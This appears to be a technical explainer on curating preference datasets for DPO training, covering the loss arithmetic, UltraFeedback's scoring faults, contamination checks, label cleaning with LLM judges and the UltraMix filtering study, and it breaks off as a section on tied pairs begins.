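# Curating preference datasets: ties, rating margins, translated data and system messages

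## How a model learns from preference pairs

A preference dataset is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with the better answer marked as chosen and the worse as rejected. Developers use these datasets late in the training of chat models, when a model can already write fluent answers, to shift it towards the answers that people, or a second model standing in for them, prefer. Whoever prepares the data decides which pairs to repair, drop, translate or give extra instructions, and each decision changes what the model learns. The reasons come from the arithmetic of training, which is short enough to work through by hand.

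### From scored answers to pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a popular dataset of this kind, from 63,967 prompts. The prompts came from six public collections, some full of trick questions and others of ordinary user requests. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and had each write an answer. To make the answers more varied, they also added a randomly chosen principle, such as one about honesty, to the system message, which is the instruction placed before a conversation to set the assistant's role or rules.

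GPT-4 then scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw the four answers to a prompt together, with a written standard for every score, and had to give reasons. In a separate pass, it criticised each answer individually and gave it an overall rating. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. On 400 sample pairs, GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, because a tie was also a possible verdict. The humans agreed with one another slightly less often than GPT-4 agreed with them. The labels are therefore about as good as one person's opinion, and another careful reader would often judge a pair differently.

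Binarisation turns four scored answers into a preference pair. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used a method that many others have copied. They took the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and one of the other three, at random, as rejected. Taking the worst answer would have given clearer contrasts, but they wanted variety and a harder task for the model. The resulting dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, and researchers still train on it, as in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

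Binarisation discards two of the four answers. It also reduces the scores to an order, even when they are close or equal. The rating margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from both ends of its range. Asked how many chloroplasts hyenas have, one model explained that animals have none and got a 10, while another answered around 100 and got a 2, a margin of 8. (These are single ratings, not means of the four criteria.) At the other end, two replies to a friendly greeting both got a 7, but one was still labelled "chosen". In about half of the pairs, the two ratings differ by roughly a point or less.

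### The loss

Before any preference training, developers normally put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate given answers by raising their probability. Tunstall and colleagues tried leaving this stage out, and the model then learned nothing useful from the preference pairs. But SFT has no use for a rejected answer. To learn from a comparison one needs a formula that connects comparisons to quality, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference:

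$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, to 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances.

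The older way to use this formula has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that outputs a score for any answer, so that its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Cui and colleagues trained one on UltraFeedback alone, and on four human-labelled datasets it picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time on average. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chat model to maximize the score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, $\beta$, times the KL divergence between the two models. This divergence is the average, over answers written by the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical.

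Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), gets rid of the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the two-stage objective, reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence, whose best possible solution has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

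$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The difference in rewards is then

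$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

and the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which training averages over the dataset and tries to make small. The quantity $m$ is the implicit reward margin. It has nothing to do with the rating margin: an annotator or judge supplies the rating margin before training, while $m$ measures how far training has moved the model on this pair.

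The gradient of the loss, whose negative gives the direction of each training step, is

$$-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is the pair's weight, and it shrinks as $m$ grows.

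Take one pair with $\beta=0.1$, the value in Zephyr. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen answer is 5 higher than under the reference model (about 148 times as probable) and that of the rejected answer is 5 lower. Then $m = 0.1\times(5-(-5)) = 1.0$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0)$, or about 0.31, and the weight is $\sigma(-1.0)$, about 0.27, times $\beta$. The same pair at other moments would look like this:

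| Chosen, log-ratio to reference | Rejected, log-ratio to reference | Implicit reward margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 β |
| +5 | −5 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 β |
| −5 | −15 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.27 β |
| +20 | −20 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 β |

In the third row, both answers have become less probable than they were at the start, even the chosen one, an effect called likelihood displacement. The loss is still the same as in the second row because the rejected answer's probability has fallen further than the chosen answer's.

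The loss can fall while the rejected answer remains more probable than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the exact condition. If the reference model puts the rejected answer ahead by $c$ in log-probability, the order flips only when the loss falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $c=12$ and $\beta=0.1$, that threshold is about 0.26, so the pair in the worked example, with a loss of 0.31, would still be in the wrong order.

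### Only the order enters the loss

No score appears in these formulas. At the first step, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so $m$ is zero and the weight is $0.5\beta$ for every pair. A pair whose ratings differ by 0.1 starts with the same weight as the hyena pair, whose ratings differ by 8.

The weights spread out later in training, depending on how far the model has already separated the two answers rather than on the annotator's scores. If the rest of the data has taught the model to lean toward the rejected answer in some pair, so that $m=-1.0$, the weight of that pair rises to $0.73\beta$. This helps correct the model when the label is right, but it also means that DPO gives the most weight to mislabeled pairs when they contradict the rest of the dataset.

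Several variants of DPO take into account the strength of a preference, which the standard loss ignores. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes offset DPO, which replaces $m$ in the loss with $m-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ grows with the difference in scores. A pair with $\Delta=2$ then starts with a weight of $0.88\beta$ instead of $0.5\beta$ and needs a larger implicit margin to reach the same loss. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses data in which each comparison has a direction and a separate grade of strength, and converts the grade into a margin. Other variants, such as those in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), assign ties their own probability.

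Some evidence suggests that the lost information matters. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training image generators with DPO on only the pairs with the largest score gaps improved them faster, and to a higher final level, than training on all pairs. Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps worked worst. These results may not carry over to chat answers, but the standard DPO loss ignores scores there too, so a rating margin can influence training only through the curator's choice of pairs.

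### Only differences are learned

The bracket in the gradient subtracts one answer's contribution from the other's. If both answers open with the same sentence, the terms for that sentence cancel. DPO then trains the model on every remaining difference between the answers, whether or not it was the reason for the preference.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put this in general form. On the assumption that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws, they show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is

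$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ describe how often an answer turns up as chosen and as rejected. If the two distributions match, the ratio is 1 and there is nothing to learn. If they differ, the exponent magnifies the difference. With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer that turns up twice as often among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before normalisation. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it explains why a slight tilt in the data can produce a large change in the model.

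Training on preference pairs can move a model in the direction from the rejected answers to the chosen ones, and well past the chosen ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a trait unrelated to quality, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. A small Llama model initially averaged 5.9 sections per answer. SFT on answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs with three sections in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading, although no training answer had more than three sections. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered the average to 1.1, and using three sections in both left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

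The same thing happens with useful traits, to a lesser degree. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback down to answers from models weaker than the Llama 3 models they wanted to improve. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before training, 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, the chosen answer's own quality mattered more than the size of the quality gap between the two answers. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because using a better chosen answer also changes how it differs from the rejected one, even if a reward model scores the gap as the same size.

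Length is the best-documented unintended trait that models learn from preference pairs. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) examined dialogue data in which the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference that a person reading the pairs would hardly notice. Yet the DPO model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer still, as the exponent $1/\beta$ would suggest. The effect also depends on the starting model. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), DPO on UltraFeedback lengthened the answers of a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model by 40 to 45%, while the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training at Meta,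 stayed the same length.

A curator can help prevent such accidents by making sure that a trait appears in both chosen and rejected responses. Cui and colleagues included strong and weak models from the same families in UltraFeedback, partly so that no single style would always go with high scores. But reading the pairs is not enough to rule out unintended effects. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), just selecting certain pairs from a general preference dataset was enough to make several models more sycophantic.

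### How researchers measure the result

Most experiments on preference data report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge prefers the trained model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. The AlpacaEval benchmark makes these comparisons on 805 instructions, with a version of GPT-4 as both baseline and judge.

Judges like long answers, which is a problem when evaluating DPO because it tends to produce them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by giving the baseline model different instructions. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, the paper introduces a length-controlled win rate. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length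 and the difficulty of the instruction, then calculates the win rate with the length term set to zero. With this correction, the same two instructions gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction removes only the effect of length. A judge's bias toward lists or a certain tone still affects the score, and if GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judges the outcome, learning a bias common to both jobs will look like improvement. Reporting the KL divergence from the reference model alongside the win rate therefore helps, because two models with equal win rates can differ greatly in how far they have diverged from it. Chen and colleagues report both, using 256 sampled outputs per model for the KL divergence.

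### The curator's decisions

When a curator starts from a dataset like UltraFeedback, it helps to work in order, because each decision applies to the pairs left by the one before. The first step is to deal with faulty records, including pairs in which the wrong answer is labelled "chosen", because filtering by score is unreliable until the scores are sound. The curator then decides whether to drop ties, keep them or use a loss that allows for them, and how large a rating margin the remaining pairs need to stay in. If the model should work in another language, the curator has to choose between translating the pairs and building new ones. A translated dataset also needs a check for traits of translation that affect one side of the pairs more than the other. Next, the curator decides whether to add system messages and to which pairs, and checks that the preference still holds once the instruction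 is there. The last step is to train with and without each change to see whether it had the intended effect.

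## Repairing faulty records and checking which answer is better

Public preference datasets often contain broken scores and incomplete or identical answers, so the first pass checks the records themselves. It starts with faults that a short script can find, then tests whether the chosen answer is really better, which is harder and requires a second judge.

### Empty, cut-off and repeated text

Empty answers are the easiest fault to find, by removing spaces and formatting marks and counting the characters left. An empty answer gives the model only the end-of-turn marker to train on. When it is the rejected answer, the pair teaches only that any text is better than stopping immediately, which a model fresh from SFT does not need to be taught. Pairs with an empty chosen answer are harmful because they train the model to stop immediately more often.

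Sometimes an answer is truncated because the model that wrote it hit its length limit, and the text breaks off in mid-sentence or inside an open code block. Checking how each answer ends catches most of these cases, and they appear as a spike at one value in a histogram of answer lengths. Training software can also truncate answers, because it drops everything beyond a maximum length. This can remove the reason for a preference, for example when the better answer to a math problem wins because of its last line. Affected pairs can be found by counting the tokens of prompt and answer together, using the tokenizer of the model to be trained. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* leaves out UltraFeedback pairs of more than 2,048 tokens to avoid this truncation. The limit varies between training runs, though. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, a comparison of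 five public preference datasets, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 2,048 tokens for most of their models but 1,024 for one of the smaller ones.

When both answers in a pair are the same text, the DPO gradient cancels out and the loss stays at 0.69, however long training runs. The model learns nothing from the pair, and the pair raises the average loss that the curator monitors. Curators can find exact copies by lower-casing the texts, collapsing spaces and comparing the results. Near-copies need a similarity score and then a human check, because a single character can determine which of two code answers is better.

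The difference between the two answers in a pair can also be irrelevant to what the pair is meant to teach. Code-Preference-Pairs, one of the five datasets, contains about 55,000 pairs made by planting bugs in working programs. The correct version has explanations in the code, while the broken version has nothing to indicate the bug. Djuhera and colleagues also found pairs in which both programs do the same thing and only the chosen one has extra comments, so DPO on such a pair trains the model to write comments.

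A repeated prompt gives one request extra weight. If the same two answers appear twice with opposite preference labels, their gradients oppose each other and keep the implicit margin near zero. Merging public datasets adds duplicates because these datasets reuse each other's data. TuluDPO, a mixture of 272,898 pairs built for post-training Llama models, overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback. Curators usually find duplicates by computing a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts. For each hash, Djuhera and colleagues kept only the pair whose chosen answer got the highest score from a reward model, even when the answers differed, because most differences were stylistic.

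Searching for telltale phrases, as curators of Dutch preference data have done, can reveal further faults in complete, well-formed answers.

### The false tens in UltraFeedback

In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data annotation software, used its own tool to sort the pairs in UltraFeedback by the score of the chosen answer, and found bad answers among the highest-scoring ones. Its staff then compared the scores with GPT-4's written critiques and found hundreds of cases where a highly negative critique accompanied an overall score of 10, the maximum. Argilla reported the bug to the maintainers and narrowed the possibly affected examples to about 2,000.

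A false 10 does more harm than most scoring errors. Binarisation chooses the highest-scoring of four answers, so one false 10 is usually enough to make a bad answer the chosen one. The pair also gets a large rating margin, so a minimum-margin filter would keep it. Dropping every answer with a 10 doesn't help either, because it would also remove the excellent answers.

The dataset could be repaired because GPT-4 had also rated the answers on four criteria. Cui and colleagues collected these ratings in a separate pass from the critiques, so a fault in one pass leaves the other intact, and an answer with an overall score of 10 and a criterion mean near 1 is suspect. A curator can run the same test on any dataset with two measures of quality by putting them on one scale, sorting the records by the gap between them, and reading those with the largest gaps.

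Argilla chose the better answer by the mean of the four criterion scores and ignored the overall score. The Zephyr paper also describes its chosen answers as those with the highest mean score, but according to Argilla, Zephyr's preference pairs were based on the overall score from the critiques. Argilla then trained Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model, from the same SFT model and with the same recipe as Zephyr, so that only the preference data differed.

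Notus won 91.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and Zephyr 90.6%, a difference of about seven instructions out of 805, which could easily be chance. Both rates are high because the baseline at the time was an older and weaker model than GPT-4. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Notus was about two points ahead on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. It scored 63.0 to Zephyr's 61.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 15.2 to 12.7 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

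These numbers don't isolate the effect of the repair. Even if every suspect example belonged to a different prompt, they would cover only about 3% of the dataset. The switch to criterion means changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs, so most of those changes must have been in pairs without faulty scores. GPT-4 often ranked the four answers differently when it rated them side by side than when it critiqued each one separately, and some of the other changes may be ties that the two rules broke differently. Comparing Notus with Zephyr therefore mainly compares two scoring rules. Argilla left open which rule would work better once the scores were sound.

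For a curator, the judge's inconsistency is arguably more worrying than the bug. A script can find 2,000 false scores of 10, but if the same judge often picks a different winner when asked in a different way, many "chosen" labels in UltraFeedback depend on which score column someone sorted by.

### Benchmark questions in the training prompts

UltraFeedback also had a fault that can't be detected from its scores. Some of its prompts came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed this out after Argilla had trained Notus. Both Notus and Zephyr had therefore been trained on questions from the benchmark, and Argilla warned that their TruthfulQA scores (54.4 and 57.5) were probably not accurate. Argilla left those prompts out of its next version of the dataset. Another version in Argilla's collection pairs each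 chosen answer with every rejected one instead of a random one. This repeats prompts on purpose, so a curator should remove duplicates before expanding a dataset this way.

Searching for exact copies misses benchmark questions that have been slightly altered, as Argilla's later work on another dataset shows. Its tutorial *Clean an existing preference dataset* compares Intel's Orca pairs with the GSM8K benchmark. The code turns each prompt and question into a list of word weights, with rarer words weighted more heavily, then computes the cosine similarity of every Orca prompt with every GSM8K question. The similarity is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. Argilla set the threshold at 0.8 after checking matches by hand. One GSM8K question, about a man who books a hotel room, appeared in the Orca pairs with "Lizzy:" in front of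 it and scored 0.82. Another had the word "Question:" added and scored 0.96.

The tutorial describes this as a comparison with the GSM8K test set, but its code loads the training questions. Overlap with the training questions doesn't expose a model to the test questions, although it does give the model practice that other models may not have had. To check for test contamination, a curator has to run the same comparison against the test questions. Word matching also misses rephrased questions and almost all translated ones, so a curator who plans to translate a dataset has to run the check first.

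### Intel's Orca pairs

The 12,859 Orca pairs had a different weakness, because nobody had compared the two answers in each pair. Whoever assembled them always marked the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo as chosen, assuming that the stronger model always gives the better answer.

Argilla tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo score both answers in every pair and give its reasons. LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt, so Argilla first shuffled each pair at random and recorded which answer had been "chosen". In about 2,000 pairs (16%), the judge scored the rejected answer higher, and Argilla swapped the two. In about 4,000 more (31%), the scores were tied. The judge scored the chosen answer higher in the remaining 6,900 or so, just over half. The true number of wrong labels may be higher, since the judge came from the same family of models as the chosen answers and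 could have favoured their style.

Argilla then kept only pairs that were not ties, whose better answer scored at least 8, and whose prompt did not match GSM8K. This left 5,922 pairs, a cut of 54%. According to Argilla, a model trained on them did better than the same model trained on all 12,859. The corrected order may not account for all of the gain, because Argilla also removed ties and pairs whose better answer scored low.

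When the judge's reply contains no usable score, the code gives the pair the status "tie", so a failed judgement looks the same as two equal answers. These cases need their own status, or technical faults will distort the curator's later decisions about ties. The code also records the shuffled order incorrectly when both answers are the same text. It labels both as "chosen", and if the judge scores them differently, the pair passes as confirmed. This is another reason to remove identical answers before paying for a judge.

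A newer edition of Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset* uses an open model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, as the judge and prints one Orca pair in full. The prompt asks for the facts in a sentence about an Amsterdam football ground, as a list of triplets. Both answers extract the same two facts, but the chosen one is a bare list, while the rejected one opens with a cheerful greeting and ends with an unrequested explanation. The original label seems right here, but a model that learns from many such pairs will learn to be curt. The tutorial also asks the judge to score two answers to an easy question, the capital of Spain, and it gives Madrid 5 and Barcelona 1. A few dozen easy pairs like this are a quick test of whether a judge's prompt and score parsing work at all.

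### Remove a doubtful pair or swap its answers?

Argilla swapped the answers when its judge disagreed with the label. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested whether this generally helps. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset, and compared the results with the same model trained on the uncleaned data. For several methods, they tested both removing the suspect pairs and swapping their answers.

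Removing faulty records usually worked better than repairing them. The most successful method treated a record as faulty when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the trained models' answers.

| Dataset | Uncleaned | Majority vote, removed | Majority vote, swapped | Single LLM judge, removed |
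|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Suppose that 90% of the labels in a dataset are right, that a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. The label and the judge agree on 74% of pairs, with both right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. They disagree on the other 26%, where the label is wrong on 8% of all pairs and the judge on 18%, so most of the disputed labels were correct. Swapping them all replaces the labels with the judge's opinions, and accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. Removing the disputed pairs leaves 74% of the data, with 97% of the labels right. The real gain is smaller because annotators and judges tend to get the same close pairs wrong, but removal still helps. Swapping helps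 only when the judge is more reliable than the labels, which is plausible for the Orca pairs because their labels came from a blanket rule.

Yeh and Li found another reason when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request to describe products without any data about them. The answers were generic or made up, and neither ranking of them would have been worth learning. In some of the Anthropic-HH pairs where the single judge and the committee disagreed, both answers suggested something harmful. On such pairs, a single judge that has to pick a winner will confirm the label about half the time and keep the pair, while a committee tends to split, which makes removal more likely.

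The benefit varies widely by dataset. Yeh and Li repeated the majority vote with four other base models, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Removal raised the average score every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it in five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The evaluation is also circular, because reward models selected the data and another reward model scored the results. If all seven share a bias that people don't, the models trained on the cleaned data will look better than they are. The study also had GPT-4o compare answers on 200 test prompts per dataset, and the models trained on the cleaned data won or tied 65 to 77% of the time. However, a rate that counts ties as successes will exceed 50% even for two equal models.

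Another of their results suggests that some of the benefit attributed to label cleaning comes from prompt selection. They kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, a rough measure of complexity, without looking at the answers. On Anthropic-HH, the resulting model won or tied 76% of comparisons, compared with 70.5% for the committee's version, although its average reward was lower (6.72 against 7.29).

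### Order-checking at scale: UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues ran the broadest test of these checks, covering TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, Code-Preference-Pairs and ORPO, a mixture of 44,218 high-scoring pairs that shares its name with a training method. Llama 3.3 70B labelled every prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and a smaller reward model, FsfairX, scored both answers. In four of the datasets, FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected answers contain planted bugs, which are easier to spot than differences in helpfulness. The comments that come with the correct versions may also have helped.

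By the arithmetic above, a fallible judge would dispute many pairs even in a perfect dataset, so 20 to 30% disagreement does not mean that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong. The disputed pairs are still more likely than average to be mislabeled, too close to call, or attached to a bad prompt.

Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture called UltraMix from the five datasets. Their initial recipe kept a pair if its prompt was of good or excellent quality and not very easy, and if the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. The chosen answer's reward also had to be above the bottom quarter of its dataset, or in the top fifth for Code-Preference-Pairs, to keep code from dominating the mixture. Deduplication left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the five.

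Results for a Llama 3.1 8B model were mixed. Its average over 14 benchmarks rose only slightly, from 54.0 with TuluDPO to 54.2. TruthfulQA rose from 56.8 to 61.5, but IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, fell from 80.4 to 79.4, and the programming test HumanEval fell from 67.2 to 65.6.

Contamination may explain part of the rise on TruthfulQA, since Djuhera and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the sources of UltraFeedback's prompts and describe no step that removes its questions. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because UltraFeedback alone raised the Llama model's TruthfulQA score by only 3.4 points over SFT, while Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised it by 9.3.

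Djuhera and colleagues blame the losses on a change in the mix of tasks. Requests for information fell from 38% of TuluDPO to 31% of the filtered mixture, and reasoning fell from 9% to 6%, while code rose from 12% to 22%. One table in the paper lists math as 5% of TuluDPO, but the chart and the full breakdown list it as 17%. The 17% figure is safer to quote because the full breakdown adds up to 100%. The drop in information requests and reasoning was an unintended effect of filtering on prompt quality and reward, which removes more examples from tasks that tend to have vague prompts or low-scoring answers.

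This explanation fits the drop on IFEval better than the drop on HumanEval. By these shares, the filtered mixture had slightly more code pairs than TuluDPO, about 37,000 against 34,000, yet the model scored lower on HumanEval. Weaker instruction-following may have hurt its coding, as Djuhera and colleagues suggest. The HumanEval drop could also be noise, since it amounts to fewer than three of the benchmark's 164 problems.

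They repaired the mixture by adding back 17,000 pairs, mainly math and code, whose order the reward model confirmed. They then added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs that had high rewards but only average prompts. Trained on the final mixture, UltraMix, which has 190,000 pairs, the Llama model scored 81.1 on IFEval, 69.1 on HumanEval and 56.0 on average. All eight models in the study, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with UltraMix than with TuluDPO, though UltraMix is 30% smaller.

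The last 0.7-point gain in the Llama model's average can't confidently be credited to the last 3,000 pairs, because the mixture must also have changed in ways not described. UltraFeedback's share fell from 9.2% to 4.4% in the same step, and adding 3,000 pairs to 187,000 cannot halve it. About 81% of the final mixture comes from TuluDPO, so UltraMix is mostly a filtered TuluDPO.

### What the order check contributed

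Djuhera and colleagues also trained on versions of the mixture with some filters left out, and on each original dataset separately, using only the order check as a filter. The scores are averages over the 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, order check only | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture, order check only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
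| Mixture, prompt quality only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Mixture, prompt quality and task balance, no order check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix, all filters | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Within the mixture, the order check performed worst when used alone. Filtering by prompt quality alone beat it for both models, and Djuhera and colleagues conclude that checking the order matters but isn't the main factor. But leaving it out of the full recipe lowered the score by more than three points.

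The second and third rows seem to conflict, since the same check helped TuluDPO but produced the worst version of the mixture. The cause is probably the pooling of five datasets, because the order check alone doesn't limit the amount of code or restore the balance of tasks. The damage is greatest in math, where the Llama model scored 13.8 on the MATH benchmark after training on the order-checked mixture, compared with 22.8 after training on order-checked TuluDPO. When applied to each of the five datasets separately, the check raised the average for both models by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

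Removing the pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one gave TuluDPO between a third and a half of the full recipe's gain. This takes one scoring run and no decisions about thresholds or task balance, so it is the study's most useful result for someone with one decent dataset and little time. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, the same check raised the average for both models, but keeping only pairs with large reward gaps lowered it, so minimum margins need separate treatment.

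### Whose preference the check enforces

A second judge has its own biases. If a curator removes every pair whose label the judge disagrees with, the remaining pairs will reflect those biases more strongly than the original dataset did, and DPO will amplify them.

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of judge. It re-scores 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback with three measures. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the marked order in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained to assess safety agreed in only 45.2%. According to the paper, when one answer is more helpful and the other safer, binarisation has to mark one as better, and UltraFeedback's labels tend to favour helpfulness. A curator who discarded every pair whose order the safety scorer disagreed with would lose more than half of the dataset, and a model trained on the rest would learn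 different priorities.

The 45.2% agreement shows a slight tilt against the safer answers. Most requests raise no safety issue, which leaves a safety scorer little basis for choosing between answers, so one would expect agreement near 50% even if the labels were neutral on safety. The result is 24 pairs short of an even split, which would seldom happen by chance (p = 0.033). It doesn't mean that the less safe answer won in 55% of cases where safety was at stake. Measuring that rate would require scoring only the prompts with a real conflict.

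The study also helps address a doubt about UltraMix, whose checking model was trained partly on UltraFeedback's labels and might have agreed with them for that reason. One of the study's two general-purpose models was never trained on UltraFeedback, but it agreed with the labels 73.0% of the time, close to the roughly 75% that Djuhera and colleagues found. Training on the labels therefore seems to have added little to the agreement.

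Agreement between general-purpose judges is still weak evidence that a label is right, because the judges are trained on similar data and can share a bias toward long or neatly formatted answers. A committee like the one Yeh and Li used evens out its members' individual biases, but not the ones they share. The curator therefore has to decide what "better" means for the model at hand before choosing a judge. Someone building a medical assistant might reasonably want a stricter safety standard than UltraFeedback's, and in that case a safety scorer's disagreement with a label is a reason to recheck that pair.

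A faulty check is fairly easy to spot from what it removes. If it cuts 40% of the advice questions and 10% of the math, it has changed the task mix, as the first version of UltraMix did. If the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers widens after filtering, the judge is probably selecting for length. Reading 50 or 100 of the disputed pairs with the labels hidden gives a rough idea of how often the judge is right. Argilla kept the original order of every Orca pair in separate columns, along with the scores and reasons from its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, so anyone who disagrees with the judge's decisions can undo them.

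## Deciding what to do with tied pairs

After the repairs, a preference dataset still contains pairs in which neither answer is better. Binarisation marks one answer in each pair as chosen, so a curator who reads only the finished pairs can't tell ties from clear preferences.

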